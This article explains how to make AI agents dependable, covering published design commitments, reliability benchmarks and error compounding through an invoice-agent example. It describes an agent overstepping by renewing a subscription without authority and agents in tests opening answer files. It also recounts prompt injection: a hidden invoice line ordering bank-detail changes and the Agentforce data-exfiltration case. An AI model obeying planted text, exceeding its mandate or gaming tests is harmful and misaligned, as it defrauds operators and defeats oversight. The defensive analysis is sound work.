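# Making AI agents dependable enough to serve as infrastructure: design commitments and what they cost

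## What dependable means for an AI agent, and which commitments have been proposed

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions through tools to complete a task. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent built on the same model can search a mailbox, change a database record or move money, and it continues until it finishes the task or needs a person. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and process paperwork, and other people then build on some of that output.

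Agents make mistakes, and strangers can mislead them through text the agents read. Engineers, AI laboratories and national cyber agencies have responded with lists of design commitments. A design commitment is a rule about building or running an agent that the operator promises to keep even when breaking it would be convenient. The lists overlap a good deal, but their writers have different concerns and disagree about how much an agent should do unsupervised today.

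### How an agent works

*Trustworthy agents in practice* (Anthropic, April 2026) divides an agent into a model, a harness, tools and an environment. The model is the trained network that reads and produces text. The harness is the software around it, which supplies its instructions and context, passes on its requests and returns the results. Tools are the programs the model can call, such as email or a payment system. The environment is where all this runs, including the files and networks the agent can reach.

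When a supplier emails a PDF bill to an agent that handles a company's invoices, the harness combines the company's standing instructions, the task and the text of the email, and sends them to the model. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request to another program, to look up the supplier in the vendor records. The harness runs the lookup and adds the result to the model's input. The model then requests the purchase order, finds that the amounts agree, and issues another tool call to pay invoice 118. The harness passes the payment system's confirmation back to the model, which moves on to the next email. This cycle of planning, acting, observing the result and adjusting is the agent loop. Nobody scripts the sequence beforehand, so if the purchase order is missing, the model may search the mailbox for it or contact the supplier or someone in accounts.

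That freedom separates the agent from older invoice software. *Agent security in the enterprise* (OpenAI, 2026) compares three ways of processing invoices. An employee checks the bill against the order and the vendor record and takes anything odd to a manager. Conventional software applies fixed rules and stops when an input falls outside them. An agent interprets the bill and adapts when something is missing, at the speed of software. The agent might notice that the company's document-signing subscription is about to lapse, which would hold up the invoices, infer that renewing it is part of the job, and pay. Even if the vendor is approved and the amount is within the limit, the company never authorised the agent to enter into a new contract. This can happen without an attacker and with every component acting within its permissions.

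### When an agent becomes infrastructure

An agent becomes infrastructure when other work depends on it, which can happen without anyone deciding that it should. For example, a finance team might start forecasting cash from the agent's list of unpaid bills, and then a second agent, which orders stock, might start treating "paid" on that list as proof that the supplier will deliver.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance that the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote with five partner agencies and published in May 2026, describes such a scenario. A company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at the start. Other agents come to rely on its outputs and accept its actions without checking them. An attacker who compromises one low-risk tool in the agent's workflow can then change contracts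 and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every step.

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines the dependence of system A on system B as the extent to which B's dependability affects A's, and trust as "accepted dependence". A system should be dependable enough for the dependence others place on it, so the standard varies with the use. An invoice agent may be dependable enough to prepare payments for a clerk but far from dependable enough to feed three other systems overnight.

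An AI agent that others depend on is infrastructure in the ordinary sense. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) instead uses "agent infrastructure" to mean the shared systems outside agents that shape their effects on the world, such as identity schemes and ways of reversing a transaction. It compares these systems to the traffic lights that govern a junction, as distinct from the training that improves drivers.

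### The parts of dependability

Avižienis and colleagues give two definitions of dependability. The older one is "the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted", which means there must be grounds for the trust. The newer one gives a test, which is whether the system avoids failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. For an invoice agent, the company has to decide what is acceptable before the agent starts.

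Dependability covers five attributes. Availability is readiness for correct service, and reliability is continuity of correct service. Safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and their surroundings. Integrity is the absence of improper alterations to the system, and maintainability is the ability to undergo repair and modification. Security combines availability for authorised users, integrity against unauthorised changes, and confidentiality.

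An agent can have one of these without another:

- An invoice agent that responds at any hour and mismatches one bill in ten is available and unreliable.
- One that refers every bill to a person is safe, and close to useless.
- One that pays 999 bills correctly and sends the thousandth, the largest, to the wrong account looks reliable by count. The company may not survive the exception.
- One that pays everything correctly but merges two suppliers with similar names while tidying the vendor records has damaged their integrity.
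- One with a spotless record on honest invoices may still hand over the supplier list to the first outsider who asks in the right words.

There is evidence that AI agents can become much more accurate without becoming much more reliable. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on general-assistant tasks and simulated customer service. They scored consistency across repeated runs, robustness to small changes, predictability of failure, and safety, measured by how often an agent breaks its constraints and how bad the results are. Accuracy rose substantially over that period, but reliability rose only a little. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. In the researchers' view, an agent that gets nine tasks in ten right can still help a person who checks its work, but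 it may be unfit to work alone if nobody can predict which tasks it will get wrong.

Their study leaves out deliberate attacks, so a good score on it is no evidence of security. It also focuses on how an agent behaves during a task. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds two dimensions, recoverability and governability, for agents that act on outside systems or keep a memory. Recoverability is roughly whether operators can repair the damage, and governability is roughly whether they keep control.

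Avižienis and colleagues also distinguish faults, errors and failures, which helps in sorting the commitments. A fault is the cause of an error, an error is a wrong state inside the system, and a failure is wrong service that reaches the user. Many errors never become failures. A fault from outside, such as a malicious message, can do harm only if the system already contains a vulnerability that lets it in. A designer can therefore try to remove the vulnerability, or can accept that errors will occur and stop them from becoming failures. For agents, removing the vulnerability has so far proved very hard.

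### Why a model cannot tell an order from a document

Untrusted content is anything the agent reads that its operator or user did not write or check, including web pages, emails and the results of tool calls. Prompt injection is text placed in what a model reads to make the model follow an attacker's instructions. Suppose an invoice contains a line, in white type on a white background, saying that the supplier's bank details have changed and that the vendor record should be updated and the invoice paid today. A clerk would not see the line, but software that extracts text from the PDF does so regardless of colour, so the line enters the model's context along with the amount and the due date.

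An attack on an AI agent can require very little from the victim, as a case recounted in a 2026 article by the technology publisher O'Reilly shows. In September 2025, researchers at the security firm Noma disclosed that an attacker could plant instructions in the description field of an ordinary web enquiry form connected to Agentforce, Salesforce's agent platform. The text stayed in the customer database until an employee asked the agent to process the enquiry. The employee had not clicked on anything suspicious, but the agent processed the enquiry and also sent customer data to an outside server.

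Similar attacks are decades old, and for databases there is a proper fix. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers prevent this by sending the query and the visitor's text separately, so that the database engine never interprets the text as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why nothing similar works for language models. A model receives everything as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It has no separate channel for instructions. A developer can wrap the invoice in markers and add a warning that the contents are only data, but these are just more tokens in the same sequence. Training makes a model more likely to treat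 the contents as data, but nothing guarantees that it will.

The developer also cannot tell the model to ignore all requests in documents, because the agent has to act on some of them. An invoice, for example, is a request for payment. The agent also has to act on some tool descriptions and add-on skills, which work by giving the model new instructions. An honest request differs from a fraudulent one in the authority of whoever wrote it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, NVIDIA, several universities and other organisations, points out that agents have trouble establishing that authority. A browser can usually identify the address a script came from, but a model has no comparable information about the origin of a sentence.

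It is unclear whether the problem is permanent. David C thinks it may never go away the way SQL injection did. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* goes further and conjectures that persistent attackers will always evade defences that rely on the model to keep instructions and data apart. The conjecture is based on the poor track record of defences, first for image classifiers and then for language models, and has not been proven. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, point out that ordinary computers also keep code and data in one memory, which led to many software vulnerabilities. Processors later gained a way to mark memory as non-executable. Models may eventually get a comparable protection, but a company deploying an agent now has to plan without it.

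### The confused deputy and least privilege

The more a program is allowed to do, the more harm someone can do by fooling it. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the case that gave this problem its name. Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, had a compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code. The compiler kept usage statistics, so the operators gave it permission to write files in its own directory, which also held the company's billing file. A customer ran the compiler and named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. The customer didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

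A confused deputy is a trusted program that someone with less authority misuses. Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having two sources of authority, the customer's and its own, and no way to state which one it was using. The invoice agent is in the same position. It holds the finance department's authority to pay and reads text from suppliers, so a supplier who cannot log in to the payment system can still send text to a program that has access to it.

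Hardy also noticed that the code that wrote the debugging output had been correct until the operators added the extra permission. Similarly, an agent that has drafted payments without trouble for a year poses a different risk once someone connects it to the bank, even though nobody has changed the model or its instructions.

His remedy was the capability, an unforgeable ticket that names a resource and carries the right to use it. The compiler would write the customer's output using the customer's ticket, which would not give it access to the billing file. A language model mixes its sources, so it cannot reliably keep track of whose ticket applies. David C calls it an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises designers to limit the damage. He repeats a rule of thumb from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges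 should drop to that party's. The rule is clear, but it would severely limit an invoice agent, whose main job is reading suppliers' emails. Suppliers may not release the company's money, so an agent that has just read a supplier's email may not release it either.

Least privilege, giving a program only the access that its present task needs, is the milder and more common proposal. It is harder to apply to agents than to phone apps. A phone app does a few fixed things, so its developer can list the permissions in advance, whereas an agent receives its task in a sentence, and the task may change halfway through. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) notes that an agent typically has the same access to all its tools whether or not the current task needs them. Least privilege is also an incomplete answer when the task itself is dangerous, because the invoice agent can still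 pay forged invoices even if it has only the access it needs.

### The principles of 1975

Least privilege dates from the era of shared mainframes. It is one of eight design principles for protecting stored information that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), and security courses have taught them ever since. Another is complete mediation, which requires the system to check every access to every object, including repeated ones. The policy gate applies that principle to agents. It is ordinary software outside the model that checks each proposed action against fixed rules before the action runs. Other principles call for simple mechanisms, defaults that fail safely, and protections that users find acceptable.

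Their glossary is even closer to the modern lists. "Confinement" lets a borrowed program use data while ensuring that it cannot release them. A "prescript" is a rule that someone must follow before gaining access, which leaves room for human judgement, much as an approval step does now. A "principal" is the entity that receives authorisations and is therefore "the unit of accountability". Saltzer and Schroeder had less faith in what they called compromise recording, which means reliably recording a breach instead of preventing it. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* (2012) treats it as a forerunner of today's audit logs. Nearly all the modern lists include record-keeping, though as an addition to prevention.

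### The published lists

Chan and colleagues published the earliest of the modern lists covered here in January 2025. They name three functions for systems outside the agent. Attribution ties actions to an agent and to a person or company responsible for it. Interaction covers the channels agents use to deal with others, including "oversight layers" that let someone step in. Response means reporting incidents and rolling back harmful actions. Some of this works only with wide adoption, since an agent's identity number is useless if nobody else recognises it, but a single company benefits immediately from oversight and rollback.

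*Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents*, which Anthropic published in August 2025, sets out five principles: keep humans in control, make agents' behaviour transparent, align agents with human values and expectations, protect privacy, and secure agents' interactions. Anthropic's April 2026 article gives examples of their use. One of Anthropic's illustrations, similar to the invoice case, is an agent that manages expenses and finds that the company is overspending on software. The company would probably want a person to approve before the agent starts cancelling subscriptions.

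OpenAI's five commitments, from August 2026, are addressed to a company's head of security. They are to treat agents as identifiable actors, distinct from the people they serve; limit their authority to the task; assume that context is untrusted; enforce boundaries and observe actions; and deploy with a plan. OpenAI also offers a useful measure, the effective blast radius, which is the harm an agent can still cause despite its enforced controls.

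O'Reilly's 2026 article is the shortest and most opinionated. Its three commitments are least privilege scoped to each action, "zero trust" for machine identities (the system checks every request as if it came from an untrusted party), and contracts at the boundary. In its example, the contract lets a procurement agent approve invoices from registered vendors up to $50,000, but requires a person's involvement above $10,000. If the agent proposes to pay $1.2 million, the gate enforcing the contract blocks the payment, regardless of what led the model to propose it.

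The joint guidance of May 2026 comes from the national cyber security centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, and from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and National Security Agency. It recommends dozens of practices across design, development, deployment and operation, rather than a short list.

| List | Hostile inputs | Limited capability | Human control and reversal | Demonstrable actions |
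|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues, January 2025 | Left mainly to work on the agent itself | Certificates stating an agent's tools and permitted autonomy; separate channels for agent traffic | Oversight layers; rollbacks | Links to a legal identity; agent IDs; incident reports |
| Anthropic, August 2025 and April 2026 | Training against injection, classifiers, monitoring, outside testers | Users choose the tools and set actions to allow, ask or block | Approval before high-stakes decisions; review of whole plans; users can interrupt | Visible plans and explanations as the agent works |
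| Australian Cyber Security Centre and partners, May 2026 | Input checks, injection filters, attention to how far each source deserves trust | Minimum privileges, expiring credentials, isolation | Human approval for high-impact actions; reversibility; rollback to a known good version | A cryptographic identity for each agent; unified logs that agents cannot alter |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Untrusted content cannot by itself authorise a consequential action | Access limited to the task and short-lived where possible | Independent check before sending funds; separate powers to stop work and revoke access; recovery paths | Evidence linking the person, agent, task, action and effect |
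| O'Reilly, 2026 | Assume that the model will be fooled; filters only as a supplement | Privilege granted for one action at a time, within fixed limits | A person above a set threshold; reversibility where no rule fits | Authenticated actions; auditable, version-controlled rules |

None of these lists relies on the model behaving well. Even Anthropic, which puts the most work into training, says its safeguards are not a guarantee and asks customers to consider which tools and permissions they grant. All of the lists also keep people involved where the stakes are high.

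The differences are more practical and concern what should check an agent's actions. O'Reilly insists on conventional code, because a second model asked whether an action looks dangerous can be fooled by the same trick as the first. The agencies recommend a secondary agent that checks new tasks against policy, as one layer among several. OpenAI allows review by a model as long as it is never the only protection against an effect that must not happen. That seems the most sensible position, since it keeps the certainty of fixed rules and model review can still help where no rule applies.

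The lists also differ on what it means to show what an agent did. Anthropic stresses what a user, such as an accounts clerk, can see while the agent works. OpenAI and the agencies want evidence that an investigator, such as an auditor, can use months later. Chan and colleagues treat undoing an agent's actions as a separate function, while Anthropic's principles focus on stopping the agent and don't cover reversing what it has already done.

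### What stands behind the lists

Most of this is practitioners' judgement. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* comes closest to checking it, by examining eleven real attacks on products including ChatGPT, Claude Code and Cursor and identifying the security principles that each one broke. Six or seven broke least privilege. All eleven broke secure information flow, the rule that sensitive information must not reach places that aren't authorized to receive it. Among the short lists, only Anthropic's comes close to listing that rule separately, in its privacy principle. Because the paper matched attacks to principles in hindsight, it shows that the old principles describe the failures well, but not that a team following them would have ended up with a useful agent. Zhang and colleagues built a framework on four such principles and report that it kept agents useful while reducing leaks of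 private data, though they call the framework conceptual.

O'Reilly's own examples show that the gates have limits too. In the Salesforce case, the stolen data went to a domain on the company's list of approved destinations. The domain's registration had lapsed, and the researchers had bought it for about five dollars. A gate that checked the destination against that list would have let the data through. In the invoice example, the printed limits would allow a $9,000 payment to a registered vendor without human review, even if the company didn't owe the money.

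### How much autonomy to allow now

The sharpest disagreement is about which tasks agents should do at all. The agencies tell organisations to use them only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency, and to consider whether a repetitive process needs to exist before automating it. Taken literally, this rules out an agent that pays invoices. The guidance is not wholly consistent, because the agencies also ask for special credentials before high-impact actions and, when the stakes are high, for human approval on top of agreement among several agents. These controls would be unnecessary if agents never took such actions. The most likely reading is that the restriction applies now and the controls are for later, as organisations widen an agent's access in stages.

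OpenAI and Anthropic favor giving agents more autonomy from the start. OpenAI would let an agent handle routine invoices within its task, subject to an independent control, and would refer new commitments to a person. Anthropic thinks an agent's value comes from working independently, and lets users grant standing permission for routine work they trust it with. Both companies sell agents, which is a reason to read their optimism with some care, though the O'Reilly contract is just as permissive below $10,000. Chan and colleagues do not recommend a particular level of autonomy.

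The underlying dispute is about evidence. OpenAI would extend an agent's powers as teams learn that its limits work. The agencies write that small changes of wording can change the results of current tests, and that these tests only partly capture real conditions, which makes reliable validation "nearly impossible". That is surely too pessimistic for the simplest limits. A company can confirm in an afternoon that its payment system refuses transfers to unregistered accounts. Testing whether the agent will spot a forged bill from a registered supplier takes much longer and has to be repeated for each new model.

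## Choosing the tasks and measuring ordinary reliability

A company needs to know what its invoice agent could do before it can decide how dependable the agent must be. The task description is a poor guide because the agent may use any of its tools for a purpose nobody had in mind, as it did with the lapsing subscription. So the work starts with listing the actions the agent could take, before any testing.

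### Listing what the agent can do

The inventory should include every action that the agent's tools and credentials make possible, even those nobody wants it to take. For each action, the company records what it reaches, its worst effect, whether the company could undo that effect, and which inputs could influence the agent. The inputs matter even when nobody is attacking, because a badly scanned bill can mislead an agent just as a forged one can.

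| Action | What it reaches | Worst effect | Can the company undo it? | Inputs that can influence it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the accounts mailbox | All supplier correspondence | Confidential terms enter the model's context and leave by some outgoing route | No, once they have left | Every email and attachment |
| Look up orders and vendors | Supplier list, prices, open orders | The agent matches a bill to the wrong order | Yes, until someone pays | Names and order numbers on the bill |
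| Email a supplier | Any address | The agent discloses prices or accepts new terms | No | The supplier's messages, looked-up records |
| Change a vendor's bank details | Vendor records | Every later payment to that supplier goes astray | The record, yes; the payments, perhaps not | Emails and PDFs |
| Mark a bill as paid | The list that the cash forecast and the stock-ordering agent use | Other systems act on a false entry | The entry, yes; decisions based on it, only partly | Payment confirmations, the agent's earlier results |
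| Draft a payment | The payment queue | A clerk approves a wrong draft | Yes, until its release | Bill, order, vendor record |
| Release a payment | The company's bank account | Money goes to the wrong party | Only if the bank or the recipient cooperates | All of the above |
| Renew a subscription | The bank account and a new contract | The company is bound to terms it never chose | Depends on the contract | Renewal notices, the agent's own inferences |

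OpenAI defines three measures that summarise such a table. The reachable surface is the data and systems the agent can access, what it can do there and where it can send things. Here that means the mailbox, the company's records, the payment system and any email address. The effective blast radius is the harm that is still possible with enforced controls in place. The maximum completed effect is the most serious action the agent can complete before someone or something else has to make a separate decision.

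Suppose the payment system refuses any account that is not in the vendor records and refers payments above $10,000 to a clerk. The maximum completed effect can still exceed $10,000, because no independent decision interrupts a series of smaller payments. An agent that mistook a batch of old statements for new bills could release sixty payments of $9,000 overnight, or $540,000 in total. A daily limit would cap the total. The vendor check also fails if the agent can change bank details, because the agent could then register the wrong account itself. For this reason, OpenAI advises reviewing capabilities in combination as well as individually.

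The effective blast radius includes more than the money. It also covers the false "paid" entry that the stock-ordering agent relies on, and anything confidential that the agent can disclose. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Requiring a person to approve each reply limits what the agent can send, but the agent has still read sensitive records, and approval doesn't block other ways for their contents to get out.

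An action stays in the table unless an enforced control prevents the agent from taking it. To remove the row for changing bank details, the company must therefore withdraw the agent's permission, not just instruct it never to make such changes. Withdrawing the permission is probably practical, since suppliers seldom change banks and a clerk can handle the few that do. Xu (2026), in *AI Agent Systems*, sorts actions in much the same way, from read-only queries to irreversible ones such as payments, and proposes extra checking for the irreversible ones.

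### An agent, a fixed program or neither

Some of these actions don't need an agent. If a supplier sends bills in a structured format with a valid order number, ordinary software can match and pay them the same way every time. An agent is worth using, despite being less predictable, when the input varies too much for rules, such as a scanned bill with a handwritten correction or an email disputing last month's total. Sometimes the company can shrink or drop the process instead, as the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners suggest. For example, a company that gets forty bills a month from one courier could ask for a single monthly statement, which would leave fewer chances for a mistake.

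These options combine well. The agent can turn a messy bill into a structured record, and a fixed program can then compare the record with the order and compute the amount. This removes the model's arithmetic as a source of error, though its judgement can still be wrong.

The agencies' advice to keep agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks is easier to apply to actions than to whole agents. Looking up an order is low-risk, and so is drafting a payment if someone checks the draft, but releasing the payment is not. The "non-sensitive" condition is harder to meet. The mailbox contains bank details and contract terms, so on a strict reading the invoice agent fails at the first row. A company that goes ahead anyway departs from the guidance and should write down why. The agencies also describe how to widen use by granting access and autonomy in phases, evaluating continuously, and taking autonomy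 back after failures.

One argument for moving faster is that, as OpenAI warns, controls that make legitimate work difficult can push users toward less governed alternatives, such as an employee's private chatbot account. A company that keeps the agent away from payments also saves less labour than it hoped. Both are reasons to extend the agent's role to a particular action, but only once there is separate evidence that the agent performs that action reliably.

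### Reliability without an attacker

The most thorough framework for gathering it comes from the study by Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton cited above, which found that reliability has risen much less than accuracy. They used 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark, which involve web browsing and handling files, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The airline set originally had 50 tasks, but they excluded 24 that contained errors such as wrong answer keys. Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers also reworded each instruction five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, changed data formats, and asked the agent afterwards how confident it was.

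Consistency is the first of their four dimensions. For outcomes, they score each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. Five successes out of five score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, so a high score doesn't show that an agent is useful. The overall consistency score also counts whether the agent takes similar steps and uses similar resources each time. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit. Results also depend heavily on the type of task. Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists its consistency as 0.61 on one benchmark and 0.84 on the other.

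In the robustness tests, most agents coped well with failed tools and altered formats but, surprisingly, some did noticeably worse when the same request was reworded. Tests for an invoice agent should therefore include both "settle this" and "please pay the attached".

Predictability has two parts, calibration and discrimination. An agent is calibrated if it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks it rates at 80% confidence. It discriminates if it gives higher confidence to the tasks it will get right than to those it will get wrong. An agent that reports 90% confidence on every bill and is right on 90% of them is perfectly calibrated, but a clerk can't use its scores to decide which bills to check. Calibration has improved in recent models, but discrimination has not improved on the general-assistant tasks. On the customer-service tasks, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 could raise their accuracy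 even modestly by declining the cases they were least sure of. A rule that sends low-confidence bills to a person therefore needs testing on the company's own bills before anyone relies on it.

Newer models broke fewer safety constraints. Across all models, the most common violation in customer service was a wrong charge or refund, which is a problem for anyone automating payments. The researchers exclude safety from the overall score because averaging could hide a rare disaster among many harmless runs.

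Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists overall scores from 0.69 to 0.87 for agents whose accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%. The range of overall scores is narrow partly because agents earn credit for failing consistently and because robustness to faults was already close to its maximum. A score of 0.87 is therefore not an 87% success rate. The study used only one harness per benchmark, and another AI model judged the violations. Its numbers may not carry over to invoices, so it is most useful as a list of things to measure.

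Consistency is worth measuring separately from accuracy because two agents with equal accuracy can differ a great deal in how consistently they fail. If one always fails on credit notes, the company can route credit notes to a clerk. If the other fails on a different tenth of the bills each time, the company can't tell in advance which bills to route. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model that is always right is automatically consistent, but point out that agents are far from perfect accuracy.

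### Succeeding every time

That distinction also determines the results of repeated runs. If an agent succeeds in 90% of runs, and the runs are independent with the same odds, its chance of succeeding eight times in a row is 0.9⁸, or 43%. If it always handles nine kinds of bill correctly and always fails on the tenth, it succeeds eight times in a row on 90% of the kinds. Real agents fall somewhere between, and only repeated runs can reveal where. Researchers usually report both the share of tasks an agent completes at least once in k attempts (pass@k) and the share it completes in all k (pass^k).

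*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), the largest recent test on office work, ran 507 business tasks 20 times each. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58.3% of single runs, and its estimated rate of succeeding 20 times out of 20 was 46.9%. If every task had a 58.3% chance of success on each independent run, 20 straight successes would happen about twice in 100,000 attempts, so most of this agent's successes must come from tasks it can do every time or almost every time. GPT-5.2, one of the models in the Princeton study, succeeded in 46.3% of single runs and only 11.8% of the time on all 20. Consistency improved far more than accuracy between these two models, which is a better result than the Princeton trend would suggest, though on different tasks. A successful demonstration can still be very misleading, since Kimi-K3 solved 93.9% of the tasks at least once but only 17.6% every time.

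*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) found a similar pattern in 467 tasks made of dependent calls to other programs. Given five attempts at each task, every model solved between 85% and 92% of the tasks at least once, but the share solved in all five attempts ranged from 42% to 86%. The frontier models' success rates fell only 1.8 to 3.8 points between a single run and all five, while GPT-5.4 mini's fell 26.3. This seems to contradict the Princeton finding that smaller models are often at least as consistent. Part of the explanation may be that the Princeton score rewards consistent failure, while pass^k counts only consistent success, which is what matters when choosing a model to pay bills.

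Even the newest models differ in how consistently they repeat a success. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of difficult programming work, Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks in at least one of five runs on 47 tasks, and in all five on 9. The figures for GPT-6 Astra were 36 and 15. A team that can check several attempts and keep the best would prefer Opus 5.5, while a team that needs a single unattended run to be right would prefer Astra. Claude Fable 5.1's results on individual tasks varied most from run to run, but its overall score was the most stable because the variations cancelled out across tasks.

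Models can be unreliable even on easy tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) groups 544 simple prompts into families of four rewordings, runs each prompt four times, and passes a family only if all 16 runs succeed. The best five models got 96% to 98% of single runs right, but the small differences between them became large when all 16 runs had to succeed.

An agent also has to recognize when to depart from the usual procedure. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents doing multi-stage analysis proceed, divert or stop as they should. Among the tasks that called for a diversion, 11 of 13 agents had none on which they got every decision right in all three attempts, and the best agent did so on 11%. An invoice agent faces the same choice when a bill should go to the legal department instead of the payment queue, and a test set of ordinary bills would not show whether it chooses correctly.

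### Errors over many steps

Processing a single bill may take ten tool calls, and a month-end reconciliation may take fifty. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and any error ruins the result, then a task of N steps succeeds with probability p^N. A fifty-step task therefore succeeds 61% of the time when each step is 99% reliable, and 95% of the time when each step is 99.9% reliable. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that at 99% per step, the chance of success drops below one half at 69 steps, and treats the formula as only a baseline.

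Each of its assumptions fails in practice. The steps are not equally reliable, because later ones can depend on information the agent has lost. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, describes how harnesses compress a long history to save space and may drop an early constraint that hasn't come up since. An agent could lose an instruction to hold all payments to one supplier this way by the fortieth bill.

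Agents also often fail to recover from their errors. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), AI judges examined 1,122 runs in which an agent had made a mistake. In 69.5% of them the agent never recovered to solve the task, and in 38.5% it never flagged the error in its reasoning. Faulty reasoning and planning caused 46% of first mistakes, while faulty actions made up only 24% of first mistakes but 45% of all mistakes. Many of the visible errors were therefore consequences of an earlier bad decision. For invoices, this suggests checking the match between bill and order before checking the resulting payment.

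The other 30% of those runs did recover, which the simple formula rules out. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* models a run as clean, contaminated by an error, or failed. In its illustrative figures, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error at each step, and an existing error has a 5% chance of turning into a failure. Over fifty steps without repair, 43% of runs avoid failure. If each step also has a 50% chance of repairing an existing error, 88% do. The 3% chance of a new error is the same in both cases, so a company can gain a lot from checks that catch errors early, even if it can't improve the AI model.

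It is hard to say whether real agents generally do better or worse than the formula predicts. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested ten models on tasks of increasing length. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of the short tasks, so the formula predicts 33% on tasks four times as long, but it succeeded on only 22.2%. The paper attributes such gaps to errors that persist. But the average for all ten models fell from 76.3% to 50.5%, well above the formula's prediction of about 34%. Three of the strongest models stayed at 79% or above on the longest tasks. The formula is a useful warning about long tasks, but measuring an agent's reliability on them still requires running them.

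Errors are also correlated between models, which matters if a second model is meant to check the first. The data company Toloka reports in *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move* that when models from two laboratories both failed a task, they shared at least one identical error 71% of the time, against 30% expected by chance. Toloka has a commercial interest in evaluation, and its tasks are specifically about company policies. Still, if two models each miss one bad bill in a hundred, together they will probably miss far more than one in ten thousand.

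### How many trials are enough

A run of successes is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − f)^n. To show with 95% confidence that f is below 1 in 1,000, n must be large enough that an agent with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would have less than a 5% chance of n straight successes. That takes 2,995 trials. If one trial fails, the requirement rises to about 4,700. The number of trials needed with no failures is roughly three divided by the failure rate, so showing a rate below 1 in 100 takes about 300.

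These numbers are valid only if the trials are independent and drawn from the work the agent will do. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) separates variation between runs of one task from variation between tasks. Running 30 invoices a hundred times each gives 3,000 trials, which are enough to measure reliability on those 30 invoices well but provide little evidence about an invoice from the next supplier.

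Old invoices are convenient test cases because the company already knows what it should have paid, but an agent may be able to look up the answers. The Princeton group had this problem in its own tests, where some agents could open a file containing the answers and others found copies of the benchmark online. An invoice agent with access to the ledger could likewise look up what the company paid, and its score would then not measure whether it can process invoices correctly. To prevent this, the test copy of the ledger has to end before the first test invoice arrives.

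Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) estimates that autonomous operation will need between 99.9% and 99.999% reliability in systems where failure could endanger the public. It reports no agent close to that level as of March 2026. Demonstrating 99.999% reliability would take about 300,000 trials without a failure. A finance department will not run that many, but it can measure the agent's errors of judgement down to a rate of about 1 in 100 and rely on fixed limits, which are much easier to test, to keep the remaining errors small.

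### Agents in power grids, robots and networks

Engineers who work on critical systems have mostly settled on giving agents bounded autonomy. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz et al., 2026) surveys agents for power grids, vehicles and robots, high-performance computing, and communication networks, and finds that the most credible designs in all four fields take this approach. In power systems, the language model interprets an engineer's request and picks the analysis, and a conventional solver computes the flows. One design, Grid-Agent, tries each remedy in a sandbox and can roll it back. In robotics, a simple controller that engineers have verified can take over from the learned planner before an unsafe command reaches the motors. In networks, an operator's request is translated into an intermediate language before it becomes a configuration.

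This agreement shows what careful engineers chose to build, but nobody compared these designs with unrestricted ones in service. Al-Refai and colleagues treat it as strong evidence that unrestricted autonomy is not yet viable in critical infrastructure, but the evidence is weaker than they suggest. The designs were also tested narrowly, on standard test grids, curated tasks and historical records. A model that advises grid dispatchers could give the right recommendation too late in a rare emergency. Drone agents that scored 0.95 or higher for mission success and safety could lose 30% to 40% in robustness on a poor network. Few of the robotics studies measured how often the planner proposes something unsafe, so for most of them nobody knows how much the safety controller contributes to safety.

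The survey does point to a vehicle safety practice worth copying: defining the conditions under which the system has been shown to work, and a fallback for everything else. For the invoice agent, the conditions might cover bills in two languages and three currencies, from suppliers with at least a year's history. Ordinary software can check most of those conditions and send any bill that fails them to a clerk.

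### What testing costs, and when to repeat it

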